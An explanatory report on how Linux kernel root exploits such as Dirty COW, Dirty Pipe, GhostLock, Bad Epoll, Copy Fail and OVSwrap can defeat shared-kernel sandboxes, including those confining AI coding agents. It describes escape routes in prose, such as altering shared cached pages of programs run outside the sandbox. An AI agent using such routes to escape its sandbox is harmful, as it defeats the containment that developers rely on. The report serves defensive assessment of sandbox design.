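# What the history of Linux kernel root exploits says about the strength of shared-kernel sandboxes

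## What is a shared-kernel sandbox, and why can one kernel bug defeat it?

A sandbox limits what a program can do to the rest of the machine. In a shared-kernel sandbox, the kernel that runs the rest of the machine also enforces these limits. The kernel is the core of the operating system, with full control of the hardware, and it serves every program. Linux containers are shared-kernel sandboxes, and Chrome uses one to confine web pages on Linux. Several coding agents, which let an AI model read and edit a developer's files and run commands on the developer's machine, also use one. The sandbox is meant to keep a bad command from reaching anything outside the current project.

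A program in a shared-kernel sandbox starts about as fast as an unconfined one and can use the developer's own compilers and files. But every limit on the program depends on the kernel working correctly. From time to time someone finds a bug that lets an ordinary program take control of the kernel, and therefore its own sandbox. The public record of these bugs, from Dirty COW in 2016 to several in 2026, is one way to judge how strong the confinement is.

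### What the kernel does

A running program is called a process. The processor runs ordinary processes in a restricted mode, in which they can calculate and use their own memory but cannot directly access the disk, the network card or another process's memory. Kernel code runs in an unrestricted mode. When a process needs something it cannot do in restricted mode, such as opening a file or creating a socket (an endpoint for communication, usually over a network), it makes a request to the kernel, known as a system call. The processor switches to the unrestricted mode, and kernel code checks the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns control to the process.

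Linux offers more than 300 system calls, and some of them give programs access to far more kernel code than you would expect from their names. The call that creates a socket, for instance, is used for ordinary internet connections, but it also gives access to protocols and services that few programs ever use.

The kernel keeps a record of each process in its own memory and uses it to decide what to refuse. The record holds the process's user account, its capabilities (the separate powers into which Linux splits an administrator's authority) and any sandbox rules that apply to it. Root, the administrator's account, normally holds every capability. According to *The Linux Kernel threat model*, in the Linux kernel documentation, an unprivileged user can by default keep files and memory private from other unprivileged users, and nobody without elevated capabilities can alter the kernel's memory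 or configuration. A bug that breaks these guarantees is a security breach. Root's actions on the machine itself never count as a breach, because the kernel already trusts root. A local privilege escalation is an attack in which a process already running on the machine gains root.

These records are all data in memory, and only kernel code protects them. A process that can write to kernel memory can change its own record to make itself root, detach its system call filter and drop its file restrictions. Nothing above the kernel would detect or block the change. *Kernel Self-Protection*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, assumes that in the worst case an unprivileged local attacker can already read and write kernel memory at will.

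Becoming root is different from controlling the kernel, though exploits often achieve both. A process that only gains root's user ID inside a sandbox is still subject to the sandbox's filter and file rules. A process can also do damage outside its sandbox without becoming root, for example by changing a file that its rules mark as read-only. In this report, an escape therefore means gaining access outside the sandbox that the sandbox's policy forbids. Some root exploits lead directly to an escape, while others need a further step, which a sandbox may block.

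### What the sandbox is made of

Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* describes how Chrome combines several kernel features to confine a process and to reduce the amount of kernel code exposed to it. Confinement determines what the process may access while the kernel works properly, and the amount of exposed code determines how many kernel bugs the process can trigger. The features below differ considerably in how much they contribute to each purpose.

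A namespace gives a process its own view of a resource that the machine's processes otherwise share. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, which cover mounted file systems, process numbers, network devices, user accounts, host names, clocks, message queues and control groups (the kernel's system for rationing resources). A process in a network namespace with no outside connection cannot reach the internet, even if the rest of the machine can. Creating a namespace requires administrator powers, except for user namespaces, which have required no privilege since Linux 3.8.

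Any user can create an unprivileged user namespace and hold full administrator powers inside it but none outside, according to the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*. Those powers are enough to create all the other types of namespace, which is how bubblewrap, a small program that several coding agents use, can build a sandbox without root's help. Namespaces don't cover everything, and the kernel lets only root on the host machine do things like set the calendar clock or load kernel modules (pieces of code added to a running kernel). Processes in a namespace also still use the host's kernel, and the powers inside a user namespace let an ordinary user run kernel code that would otherwise be off limits, such as the code for mounting certain file systems.

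Seccomp limits which system calls a process may make. The process gives the kernel a small program, called a filter, which the kernel runs at the start of every later call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments, and its result makes the kernel allow the call, fail it with an error, kill the process, or take one of a few other actions. A process without administrator powers can install a filter on itself once it has set no_new_privs, described below. Its children inherit the filter, and if several filters apply, the kernel applies the strictest result.

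A system call filter cannot follow pointers (arguments that give only the address of some data), and file names reach the kernel as pointers. A filter can therefore forbid opening files altogether, but it cannot allow one directory and forbid another. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for reducing the kernel code that a process can reach.

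Landlock, which entered the kernel in Linux 5.13, handles the directories. A process uses it to limit its own access to parts of the file system and, on newer kernels, to network ports and some kinds of contact with processes outside the sandbox. Any process can restrict itself this way without special privileges (Mickaël Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). Child processes inherit the restrictions, and a restricted process can add to them but never lift them. Landlock does not restrict some operations, such as changing a file's permissions or owner where the ordinary rules allow it, or using files that the process opened before the restrictions took effect.

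Salaün designed Landlock to control access, not to reduce the amount of kernel code a process can reach. The first guiding principle in *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026) is that rules should govern kernel objects, such as files, and leave the filtering of system calls to seccomp. When a process requests a forbidden file, the kernel still runs the code that leads up to the refusal. According to the October 2026 documentation, the newest version of the interface also lets a process have Landlock deny it new namespaces and capabilities. This closes off some kernel code, provided that the sandbox asks for those rules and the running kernel supports them. Even so, when Salaün proposed a written threat model in July 2026, in *[PATCH v1] landlock*, he called Landlock the access-control layer of a sandbox and "not the whole sandbox".

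The remaining piece is no_new_privs, a setting that stops a process from gaining privileges by running another program. Some programs, such as sudo, normally start with root's powers no matter who launches them. Once a process has set no_new_privs on itself, those programs start without the extra powers when the process or any of its descendants launches them. The setting cannot be switched off. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* notes that it affects only privileges gained by launching a program. A process can still gain privileges by exploiting a kernel bug or creating a user namespace.

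### One test run, from the agent to the kernel

Suppose a coding agent has edited some code and is about to run the project's tests. The agent runs as an ordinary process under the developer's account. It starts a helper such as bubblewrap, which creates the namespaces, sets up a view of the file system where only the project directory is writable, and sets no_new_privs. Some agents may also add Landlock rules and a seccomp filter. The helper then launches the test runner, and every process the tests start inherits the same restrictions. The restrictions therefore also apply to code in downloaded packages, which perhaps nobody on the project has read, and to code the model has just written.

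One of the tests opens a file. The system call takes the processor into the kernel, where the seccomp filter runs first and allows the call, because almost every test suite needs to open files. The kernel looks up the name in the process's own view of the file system. It checks the ordinary file permissions and the Landlock rules, then passes the request to the file system code. When the test reads the file, the data usually comes from the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copy of file contents, which all processes on the machine share. If the test had tried to open the developer's private keys, a well-configured sandbox would have stopped it, either because the keys were absent from the process's view or because the Landlock rules blocked access.

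A kernel bug takes effect after the filter has allowed the system call. From the name lookup onward, the processor is running kernel code in unrestricted mode on input that the test supplied, and a mistake anywhere in that code may be enough to defeat the sandbox. The filter can keep faulty code from running by blocking the call that leads to it, but once that code runs, the remaining checks may no longer matter.

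Copy Fail, which the security firm Theori disclosed on 29 April 2026, shows how one kernel bug can defeat a shared-kernel sandbox. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (2026) describes a fault in the kernel's cryptographic interface that let an unprivileged user change the page cache copy of another user's file, four bytes at a time. The file on disk stayed the same, so tools that compare files with stored checksums did not detect the change. The exploit used a socket rather than an ordinary file request, and the kernel did not handle the change as a write to the file, so a rule against writing to that file did not apply. Because the whole machine shares the page cache, a program outside the sandbox could read the altered contents.

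A virtual machine adds a second kernel between the confined code and the host's kernel. A program called a hypervisor simulates hardware, and a separate guest kernel runs on it and handles the test suite's system calls. An exploit like Copy Fail would give the tests root inside the guest and access to whatever the developer had shared with it, which would normally include the project. The host's kernel controls access to the developer's other files, and the guest's processes cannot make system calls to that kernel directly. To reach those files, the attacker needs another bug, in the hypervisor or the simulated devices, and such bugs do exist.

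### The conditions for an escape

A process can escape a shared-kernel sandbox through the kernel only if an exploitable bug exists, the sandbox lets the process reach it, and the machine is not yet running a kernel with the fix. These conditions determine only whether a process could escape. The history of kernel bugs provides little evidence about whether one would try.

Many kernel bugs are not exploitable. The kernel keeps its own code unwritable, loads itself at an unpredictable address and places secret values in memory to detect overwriting, so an attacker who finds a bug may still be unable to use it to take control. A recognised vulnerability receives a public identifier called a CVE. Researchers call the vulnerability a zero-day while no fix is available, and an n-day once a fix is public but some machines still lack it.

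Whether a sandboxed process can reach a kernel bug depends mostly on the seccomp filter and on what the namespaces allow. Docker, whose software runs containers, ships a default filter that blocks around 44 of the 300-odd system calls, and calls the result "moderately protective". Docker added several entries to its list because of past bugs. It blocks io_uring, a fast interface for file and network operations, because attackers could use its vulnerabilities to break out of containers. After Copy Fail, it also blocked sockets for the kernel's cryptographic interface, citing that bug's CVE. When Copy Fail was disclosed, the default filter in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, let the attack through.

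Tight filtering is even harder for coding agents. Chrome's developers say that writing a filter requires an exhaustive list of the system calls the confined code might make, including calls from third-party code, and that this list is difficult to compile even for a browser. An agent's sandbox has to work with whatever compiler, package manager or test suite the next project needs, so its filter will tend to be looser.

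The last condition concerns the exposure window, which runs from the moment an exploit is available until a given machine runs a fixed kernel. A fix usually goes first into the mainline kernel, the main development version. Maintainers then copy it to the stable kernels, which are the maintained release series, and Ubuntu, Debian and others build it into the distribution kernels that most people run. The fix for Copy Fail reached mainline on 1 April 2026, four weeks before the disclosure. According to Schneier on Security, distributions were still rolling out repaired kernels on 12 May, when a working exploit had been public for almost two weeks. The threat model in the Linux kernel documentation makes the administrator responsible for keeping the system up to date, so the kernel's guarantees do not cover machines that lag behind. On a laptop, the administrator is usually the developer, who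 in most cases also has to restart the machine before the new kernel takes effect.

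## Which root exploits work through system calls that every program needs?

Dirty COW (2016), Dirty Pipe (2022), GhostLock (2026) and Bad Epoll (2026) each let an ordinary process gain root through system calls that almost every program makes. These calls map files into memory, move data through pipes, take locks and wait for events. Compilers and test runners need them, so a sandbox's filter has to allow them. Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe change the page cache, while GhostLock and Bad Epoll corrupt the kernel's own records.

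### How processes share the page cache

The kernel manages memory in pages, usually 4 kB each. Kellermann's *The Dirty Pipe Vulnerability* explains that when a process reads a file, the kernel copies the pages that hold the data from the disk into the page cache, and then copies the data from there to the process. The pages stay in the cache until the kernel needs the space, so the next process to read the file doesn't have to wait for the disk.

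Copying takes time, so Linux offers ways to avoid it. A process can map a file, which makes the cached pages appear directly in the process's memory. It can also use the splice system call to send a file into a pipe, a one-way channel between processes. The kernel then puts a reference to the cached page into the pipe instead of copying the data. Either way, a process that is only allowed to read the file now has a direct connection to memory that every other reader of the file depends on. The kernel must prevent anything the process does later from changing that memory.

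The kernel checks file permissions, read-only mounts and Landlock rules when a process opens a file or asks to change it. The file's cached pages have no such protection, because the kernel must always be able to write to them, for instance to load data from disk. If a bug makes the kernel write to a cached page by mistake, none of those checks runs.

Sandboxes are exposed to exploits that change cached file pages because they often mount the host's own compilers and libraries read-only. Programs inside and outside the sandbox then share the same cached pages, so a change made from inside also reaches programs outside, as with Copy Fail.

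### Dirty COW

A process can map a file privately, which lets it change its own view of the contents without changing the file. To save memory, the kernel at first gives the process the shared page and makes a private copy only when the process tries to write to it. Programmers call this copy-on-write, the "COW" in Dirty COW.

Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195) was a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. The kernel made the private copy shortly before it wrote the new data. If the copy disappeared in between, the kernel looked the page up again, found the shared original and wrote to that. The Linux Foundation's *How Bad Is Dirty COW?* (2016) explains that an unprivileged user could use this fault to replace a system program with a malicious version.

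The fault affected every kernel from version 2.6.22 on, according to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel memory subsystem copy on write mechanism contains a race condition* (2016), so it lasted more than nine years. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, had tried to fix the underlying problem "badly" eleven years before the 2016 fix, he wrote in the message that came with it (carried over to an older kernel series in Tarreau's *mm*, 2016). Another developer then undid that attempt because it caused trouble on IBM mainframes. The race was purely theoretical at the time, Torvalds wrote, but became easier to trigger as the kernel's memory management became more scalable. The 2016 fix adds a separate marker to record that the kernel has made the private copy, and checks that the marker is still valid before writing. It reached users in versions 4.8.3, 4.7.9 and 4.4.26. This fix was only partial,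 according to Wilson and Jayawardena's *Dirty COW*, and developers completed it in 2017.

Attackers were using Dirty COW before kernel developers fixed it. Phil Oester, who reported the bug, recovered the exploit from recordings of incoming traffic to a website he managed, which an attacker had broken into. In an interview quoted by a reader on the security firm Sophos's site, Oester said that the exploit "never fails and has probably been around for years". Almost a year after the disclosure, Trend Micro (2017) found the same bug being used by Android malware, which it named ZNIU. SecurityWeek reported ZNIU attacks in more than 40 countries.

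In *Dirty COW and clean commit messages*, Corbet (2016) thought that strong seccomp sandboxing might slow down a Dirty COW exploit but advised against counting on that. The exploit then in circulation used a special file that gives a process access to its own memory. Some systems don't provide that file, but Corbet noted other ways to reach the fault. In the comments, one reader proposed filtering out a memory-management call that the exploit needed, but another replied that some versions of the standard C library use that call to return memory to the system. The filter might therefore have worked for a single well-understood service, but in a coding agent's sandbox it would have risked breaking programs that use the call.

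### Dirty Pipe

Max Kellermann, who worked on web hosting software, found Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) by accident. From April 2021, customers occasionally complained that they could not unpack their access logs. He scanned the whole disk and found 37 corrupt files from the previous three months, with most of the damage on the last day of a month. Each file ended in the same eight wrong bytes, which were the start of a ZIP file header. Only one process on the server produced such headers, and it had read-only access to the logs. Kellermann reproduced the corruption with two very short programs and concluded that the kernel was at fault. An automated search through about 185,000 kernel changes then identified the one responsible in 17 steps.

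A pipe is a ring of buffers, each of which refers to a page of memory. If the last page is only partly full, the kernel may add more data to it. It must not do this when the page belongs to the page cache, so a flag on each buffer records whether adding is allowed. Code added in Linux 4.9 in 2016 did not reset the flags when it set up a buffer. This was harmless at first because none of the flags then had important effects. Linux 5.8 added the flag for merging data in 2020, after which a leftover value could make the kernel write pipe data into the cached copy of a file. The fix makes that code reset the flags.

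Dirty Pipe was easier to exploit than Dirty COW because it did not depend on timing. An attacker could change almost any part of a file that the process could read, but could not make the file longer. Kellermann found that the attack also worked on files marked as immutable, on read-only snapshots and on read-only mounts, including CD-ROMs, because "writing to a pipe never checks any permissions". Since the attack needs read access, the sandbox has one defence left, which is to keep files such as private keys out of the process's view of the file system. It cannot hide a system library that the process has to load.

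The changes could also disappear by themselves, because the kernel did not mark the page as modified. Unless another process changed the file in the ordinary way, the kernel did not write the altered contents to disk, and they were lost at the next restart, or earlier if the kernel dropped the page to free memory.

Kellermann reported the bug with a fix on 20 February 2022, and repaired stable kernels came out three days later. He published the details on 7 March, and Ubuntu had fixed packages ready the next day. Ubuntu's *Dirty Pipe* (2022) says that users had to upgrade and restart because no mitigation existed for a fault in core kernel code, including the pipe and splice calls. Sysdig's *CVE-2022-0847* likewise found that the attack is not prevented by seccomp or AppArmor, a system for restricting what programs may access. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added Dirty Pipe to its list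 of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use on 25 April, according to the record kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre.

### From a changed file to root

To gain privileges by changing a cached file, the attacker still has to get a privileged program to use the changed contents. Dirty Pipe's possible targets, according to the security firm Rapid7, include the stored root password and programs such as sudo that start with root's powers.

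The no_new_privs setting blocks the most direct attack, in which the confined process alters a program like sudo and then runs it. But the developer's terminal is outside the sandbox and reads the same cached page. The next time the developer uses sudo there, the kernel runs the altered program as root, and no_new_privs has no effect because the confined process did not launch it. Nor does no_new_privs help if the attacker changes a library that a background service loads as root, or an account file that the login program reads.

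An escape doesn't require root. The developer's own account can read the private keys and browser data that the sandbox is supposed to protect, so an attacker only needs to change a program that the developer runs every day. A suitable program would probably start within minutes on a developer's laptop, though an attacker might wait a long time for one on a server where little happens.

### GhostLock

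GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) is a fault in how the kernel handles locks. Threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time, use locks to avoid changing the same data at once. A thread waiting for a lock uses the futex system call to sleep until the lock is free. Futex also has a less common mode called priority inheritance. If an urgent thread is waiting for a lock that a less urgent one holds, the kernel temporarily raises the holder's priority so that it finishes sooner.

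When a thread stops waiting in this mode, a helper function cleans up the kernel's record of the wait. The helper treats the currently running thread as the one that was waiting. According to ITPro, another part of the kernel later reused the helper in a case where a different thread was waiting, so the helper clears the wrong thread's pointer. The waiting thread's record still points to memory that the kernel has since reused. This is called a use-after-free, and an attacker who controls what goes into the reused memory can often use it to take control of the kernel. The fix makes the helper look up which thread was waiting.

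The fault entered Linux in 2011, in version 2.6.39. Orgis (2026), in *Linux*, dates the fix to 21 April 2026. Nebula Security found the fault with an AI bug-hunting tool called VEGA. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Nebula's exploit succeeded 97% of the time in the company's tests, took about five seconds and also escaped from containers. Google paid Nebula $92,337 through kernelCTF, a programme that rewards working exploits against the Linux kernel. Nebula published the exploit's code, but no real attacks were known as of mid-July 2026.

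The 97% figure depends on how the kernel is configured. *Linux* (Vega Agent, 2026), a message from Nebula to a security mailing list, explains that the bug gives the attacker only a single, constrained write to kernel memory. The exploit must therefore learn the kernel's addresses some other way, which Nebula considers close to hopeless to prevent on a local machine. A build option that moves the kernel's stack (its working memory for each thread) by a random amount at every system call would keep the success rate below 2%. Nebula thought this good enough for a personal computer or a server, so the exploit poses much less risk to developers whose distributions enable the option.

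The faulty code is hard to switch off. Solar Designer (2026), in *Linux*, wrote that "since futex is core functionality there's no good mitigation". He also listed three other recent futex bugs with the same severity score, but doubted that all of them were as dangerous. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-010 Locking Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) says that systems which don't use priority inheritance are less exposed, but that all standard kernel builds contain the code. Not using priority inheritance gives little protection against a hostile process, which can make the calls itself.

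A seccomp filter could in principle do better than a machine-wide setting. The futex operation is passed as a number in the call's arguments, so a filter can block the priority-inheritance operations and still allow ordinary locking. But programs that rely on the blocked operations would fail, and someone would have to write the rule before the next such bug was found.

Patching continued after April because the first fix introduced a crash bug. Kernel developers were still working out the correction in early July, when Ubuntu listed three of its long-term releases as vulnerable or awaiting a fix. Orgis ran Nebula's test program that month and crashed a current Ubuntu system, but Debian 13 was not vulnerable.

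### Bad Epoll

Bad Epoll (CVE-2026-46242) is a bug in epoll, the kernel interface that lets a program such as a web server wait for new data on thousands of open connections at once. Browsers, network services and much of the operating system depend on epoll. One epoll object can monitor another, and the bug arises when a program closes two linked objects at the same moment. One closing operation frees an object while the other is still writing to it, which makes the bug both a race condition and a use-after-free.

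Jaeyoung Chung, a security researcher, found the bug. Schaumann (2026) passed on Chung's report to the same mailing list in *CVE-2026-46242 ("Bad Epoll") local privilege escalation on Linux, including Android*. According to the report, the gap in which the two operations collide is only about six processor instructions wide, so a normal attempt almost never hits it. Chung's exploit widens the gap and retries without crashing the kernel. It succeeded 98% and 99% of the time on kernelCTF's two test systems.

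A change in April 2023 introduced the fault, which affects kernels from version 6.4. Chung reported it on 17 February 2026. The maintainers proposed a patch the same day, but it was wrong and the discussion stalled. Chung reported the remaining problem again on 22 April, and a correct fix reached mainline two days later. Unlike the kernel modules behind Copy Fail, epoll cannot be unloaded, so installing that fix is the only remedy.

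The 2023 change introduced two races into about 2,500 lines of epoll code. Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, found one (CVE-2026-43074) but missed the other, Bad Epoll. Chung could only guess why. One possible reason is that the race window is so narrow that the dangerous sequence is hard to imagine even for someone looking at the right lines. Another is that once developers had fixed the first bug, the kernel's main memory-error detector usually didn't report Bad Epoll when it occurred, so the model may have lacked the evidence to report it. According to Vega Agent, the same detector cannot detect faults like GhostLock. An AI search of kernel code can evidently miss a serious bug even when it finds another in the same code.

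Chung writes that a process can trigger Bad Epoll from inside Chrome's renderer sandbox, which isolates the code that displays web pages and "blocks almost every other kernel bug". The report does not describe a complete attack that starts there, and the success rates come from the kernelCTF systems. The Hacker News says that the bug works on Android, but Chung had only triggered the fault on a Pixel 10 and was still working on an exploit that gains root.

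Such bugs seem to be unusual. According to Chung, only around ten of the roughly 130 vulnerabilities that researchers have exploited in kernelCTF are candidates for gaining root on Android, partly because Android never loads many of the optional modules that other exploits need. The proportion doesn't apply directly to a coding agent's sandbox, which has different restrictions, but it suggests that most kernel exploits depend on code that a system can do without.

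Even someone who knew about Bad Epoll would have trouble writing a filter to stop it. When a program adds something to an epoll object's watch list, the filter receives only the number the program uses to refer to that thing. The number doesn't show whether it is a network connection or another epoll object, so the filter would have to block epoll altogether or leave the bug reachable.

### What Chrome's filter left open

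Chrome's renderer sandbox is a good test of how much strict filtering can achieve, because Chrome's developers control most of the code inside it and have tightened its rules for years. In June 2025, Jann Horn of Google Project Zero (2025) found a kernel bug that a process inside the sandbox could reach. To see how much the sandbox would hinder an attacker, he wrote an exploit that starts with code already running in the renderer and gains the ability to write to arbitrary kernel memory.

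The bug, CVE-2025-38236, was in sockets that connect processes on the same machine. Chrome needs these sockets, but since 2021 they have also supported "out-of-band" messages, single bytes that the recipient can read ahead of the other data. Almost nothing except some Oracle products uses this feature, yet kernels with these sockets included it by default, and until December 2024 nobody could build such a kernel without it. A faulty fix in 2024 left the kernel holding a pointer to a message it had already freed, another use-after-free. Google's automated testing soon found a way to trigger this with six system calls. Horn found another way by reading the code, which took eight calls, and the chance of random testing finding the right sequence falls exponentially with each extra call.

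A program asks for an out-of-band message by setting a flag when it sends or receives data. Chrome's filter allowed sending and receiving but did not check the flags, so the renderer could use a feature that Chrome never used. After Horn's report, kernel developers fixed the bug and Chrome's developers blocked renderers from sending out-of-band messages.

The same thing had happened to Chrome before, when its filter allowed futex so broadly that a renderer could reach a bug in priority inheritance, the mode that GhostLock exploits. The filter also allowed calls that create pipes and temporary memory files without checking their flags, which exposed an obscure notification system and a type of large memory page used mainly by databases. Horn observed that these side features often seem to have more bugs than the main feature the filter was meant to allow. A filter can block them if its author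 knows they exist.

Blocking the tools attackers use to build exploits helped less than one might expect. Horn needed to make the kernel pause at a precise moment. The sandbox blocked the two usual methods, but he got a long enough pause from an ordinary memory system call. He had earlier pushed for restrictions on one of the blocked methods, and now wondered whether it had been much more useful to attackers than the ordinary call.

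The Debian kernel that Horn attacked also used the random stack placement that Nebula credits with reducing GhostLock's success rate to below 2%. His exploit could already read kernel memory at that stage, so it repeated a call until the stack landed in a suitable position. The randomness even helped him, because it lined up pieces of memory that would otherwise never have overlapped. GhostLock doesn't let an attacker read kernel memory, so Nebula's low figure may well be right for that bug on its own. The figure would be less reassuring if the attacker had a second bug that allowed this.

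Horn assumed that the attacker had already taken over the renderer, which normally requires a separate bug in the browser. An attacker can skip that step in a coding agent's sandbox, because the sandbox is meant to run newly written or downloaded code.

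## Which root exploits need user namespaces, and why do sandboxes keep them enabled?

Many kernel exploits depend on code that was reserved for administrators until user namespaces let ordinary users run it. CVE-2022-0185 is a bug in the code that sets up file systems, CVE-2024-1086 and CVE-2026-23111 are in the packet filter, and OVSwrap (CVE-2026-64531) is in a software network switch. Disabling user namespaces would block these exploits, but it would also break many sandboxes, because the sandboxing tool bubblewrap needs them too.

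### How a user namespace opens administrator code

Linux splits root's authority into capabilities, two of which matter here. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers mounting file systems and much else, while CAP_NET_ADMIN covers network configuration, such as firewall rules. When only root held these capabilities, a bug in code that required them was of little use to an attacker, because anyone who could trigger it already controlled the machine.

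User namespaces changed this through an ownership rule, which the Linux man-pages describe. Every namespace of another type, such as a network namespace, belongs to the user namespace its creator was in. When a process tries to change a network's settings, the kernel checks whether the process has the necessary capability in the user namespace that owns the network. A user who creates a user namespace and then a network namespace inside it passes this check, and can write firewall rules for an empty private network.

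A private network's firewall rules affect only that network, but the kernel code that reads and stores them also handles the host's firewall and runs with full control of the machine. A memory error in that code can therefore cause damage beyond the private network.

User namespaces can also be nested, up to 32 levels deep. When bubblewrap starts a test runner in a new user namespace, the test runner may have no capabilities there, because the kernel normally removes them when a process with an ordinary user ID launches a program. But unless something forbids it, the test runner can create a second user namespace inside the first and receive a full set of capabilities in the second one.

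### CVE-2022-0185: an integer error in file system setup

Before a file system is mounted, a program can pass the kernel options for it. For older types of file system, the kernel collects these options in a 4,096-byte buffer. It must check that each new option fits, but this check was wrong from Linux 5.1 on.

Will (2022), in *Linux kernel*, explains the error on behalf of the group that found it. The kernel calculated the remaining space by subtracting the bytes already used, plus two more, from 4,096. If the buffer already held 4,095 bytes or more, the result should have been negative, but the kernel used an unsigned integer, which cannot be negative, so the result wrapped around to an enormous positive number. Any new option then seemed to fit, and the kernel wrote it past the end of the buffer. The fix avoids the subtraction by adding the sizes together and comparing the total with 4,096.

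An attacker needed CAP_SYS_ADMIN to pass these options, but only in the current namespace, so creating a new user namespace was enough. The group had working exploits that gained root on Ubuntu 20.04 and escaped from a container on Google's hardened container operating system.

Docker's default seccomp filter blocks the calls that create new namespaces, including user namespaces. Palo Alto Networks' *What Does the Latest Linux Kernel Vulnerability Mean for Kubernetes Users* (2022) concluded that this made most Docker containers safe, but that Kubernetes clusters were probably vulnerable because Kubernetes applied no seccomp filter by default.

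CrowdStrike's *CVE-2022-0185* (2022) showed the difference a filter makes in an ordinary Kubernetes container. Without one, a process in the container created a user namespace and obtained CAP_SYS_ADMIN, but the kernel refused the same request when the container software's default filter was on. CrowdStrike tested only whether the process could get this capability, which the exploit needs to start, and not the whole exploit.

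The filter would not have protected a container that an administrator had started with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and CrowdStrike pointed out that some containers in a cluster always have it.

Kubernetes (2021) kept system calls unfiltered by default so that upgrades would not break existing programs, and acknowledged that this made containers more likely to run without a filter. According to Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp*, written for version 1.34, operators still have to turn on default filtering.

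### Two bugs in the packet filter

The kernel's packet filter, nf_tables, controls which network traffic gets through. Its rules can refer to one another and change while traffic is flowing, so the kernel has to track which memory is still in use. Both CVE-2024-1086 and CVE-2026-23111 are errors in this tracking.

In CVE-2024-1086, the kernel doesn't properly check a rule's verdict, the part that tells it what to do with a matching packet. An attacker can use a malformed verdict to make the kernel free the same memory twice. According to Wiz's *CVE-2024-1086*, the attack requires that nf_tables is enabled and that unprivileged users can create user namespaces. The public exploit succeeded 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the kernel version, and its author reported 99.4% on one version, according to The Register. It worked on most kernels from 5.14 to 6.6, a range that included Debian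 and Ubuntu systems.

The faulty code dated from February 2014, almost ten years before the fix, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Warns of Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability Exploited by Ransomware Gangs* (2025). The exploit's author published a detailed account in March 2024, and the US agency CISA added the bug to its list of exploited vulnerabilities that May. CISA later marked it as used in ransomware attacks but did not name the attackers or victims, according to TechRadar's *US government warns Linux flaw is now being exploited for ransomware attacks*.

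Openwall (2024), which runs an open-source security mailing list, suggested blocking the nf_tables module on machines that don't use it, or denying access to user namespaces on machines that don't run containers. It also suggested a tool that monitors the kernel for tampering. The tool killed the published exploit, but only at its last stage, and left the system unstable.

One extra exclamation mark, the symbol for "not" in the C programming language, caused CVE-2026-23111. Programs send changes to nf_tables in batches, and if one change fails, the kernel undoes the whole batch. Rules are grouped into chains, and the kernel counts the references to each chain so that it doesn't free one still in use. The extra "not" made the function that restored these references after a failed batch skip the entries it should have restored, so every failed batch left the count one too low. Once the count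 reached zero, the kernel could free a chain that other entries still pointed to, which is a use-after-free. The fix, released in February 2026, deleted the exclamation mark.

Oliver Sieber of the security firm Exodus Intelligence found the bug and wrote an exploit for it. Paganini (2026), in *CVE-2026-23111*, reports that the exploit succeeds more than 99% of the time on an idle machine and about 80% of the time on a heavily loaded one. A developer's laptop in the middle of a large build might be closer to the loaded case, but even a 20% success rate would be a threat. Sieber demonstrated the exploit on two releases each of Debian and Ubuntu. Another firm, FuzzingLabs, built its own for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, so the bug is exploitable on more than one distribution's kernel.

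According to the kernel project's description of the bug, reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2026-23111*, exploiting it requires the same two conditions as CVE-2024-1086. Most desktop systems and many servers meet both by default. As of June 2026, The Hacker News knew of no real attacks using it.

### OVSwrap

Open vSwitch is a software network switch used mainly in data centres to connect virtual machines. Few developers need it on a laptop, but many distributions ship its kernel module. Manizada (2026) disclosed a bug in that module in *OVSwrap (CVE-2026-64531)* on 28 July 2026.

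The module translates a program's instructions for handling packets into a longer internal form. It records the length of each internal instruction in a 16-bit field, which cannot hold a number above 65,535. For about 13 years, the module did not check whether the length fit. This was harmless because a separate limit kept the total size of all the instructions below 32 KiB, about half the field's maximum.

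In March 2025, developers removed the 32 KiB limit because it caused unpredictable failures, including in large cloud systems. Reviewers discussed reliability but not the security effect, according to The Hacker News (2026). Without the limit, an attacker could submit an instruction that grew past 65,535 bytes, making its recorded length wrap around to a small number. The kernel would then resume reading in the middle of the attacker's data and treat it as trusted instructions. The fix makes the module reject overlong instructions.

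Manizada gives no success rate but says the exploit has "logic-bug-grade reliability". Many memory exploits depend on timing or on how the kernel has arranged its memory. In OVSwrap, the kernel always resumes reading at the same point inside a single block of data, so much less can go wrong. The published exploit includes data for about 800 kernel builds and tries to work out what it needs on others.

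The exploit has more requirements than the packet-filter exploits. The machine must have the Open vSwitch module, connection tracking with support for the file-transfer protocol FTP, and sudo. The attacker also needs CAP_NET_ADMIN over a network namespace, which a user namespace supplies. No switch has to be running. The kernel can load the module automatically when a process requests it by name, so a machine where the module isn't loaded may still be vulnerable.

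Manizada tested the exploit on many distributions in their standard configuration. It worked on Debian 12 and 13, Fedora 42 to 44, Arch Linux, Ubuntu 22.04 and many others, but failed for an ordinary user on Ubuntu 26.04 and on Arch's hardened kernel, both of which restrict user namespaces. When Manizada removed the restriction and changed nothing else, both became exploitable, which is unusually direct evidence that the restriction had blocked the exploit. Oracle Linux was also safe by default, but because it doesn't install the necessary modules.

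By late October 2026 nobody had reported a real attack with OVSwrap, according to Gayathri G (2026), in *CVE-2026-64531*.

### Why browsers and agents depend on the same feature

Before user namespaces, a sandbox that changed a process's view of the file system needed a helper program that started as root, so a bug in the helper could give an attacker root. Chromium uses user namespaces to avoid such a helper, though its developers acknowledge that the feature exposed a lot more kernel code to attack.

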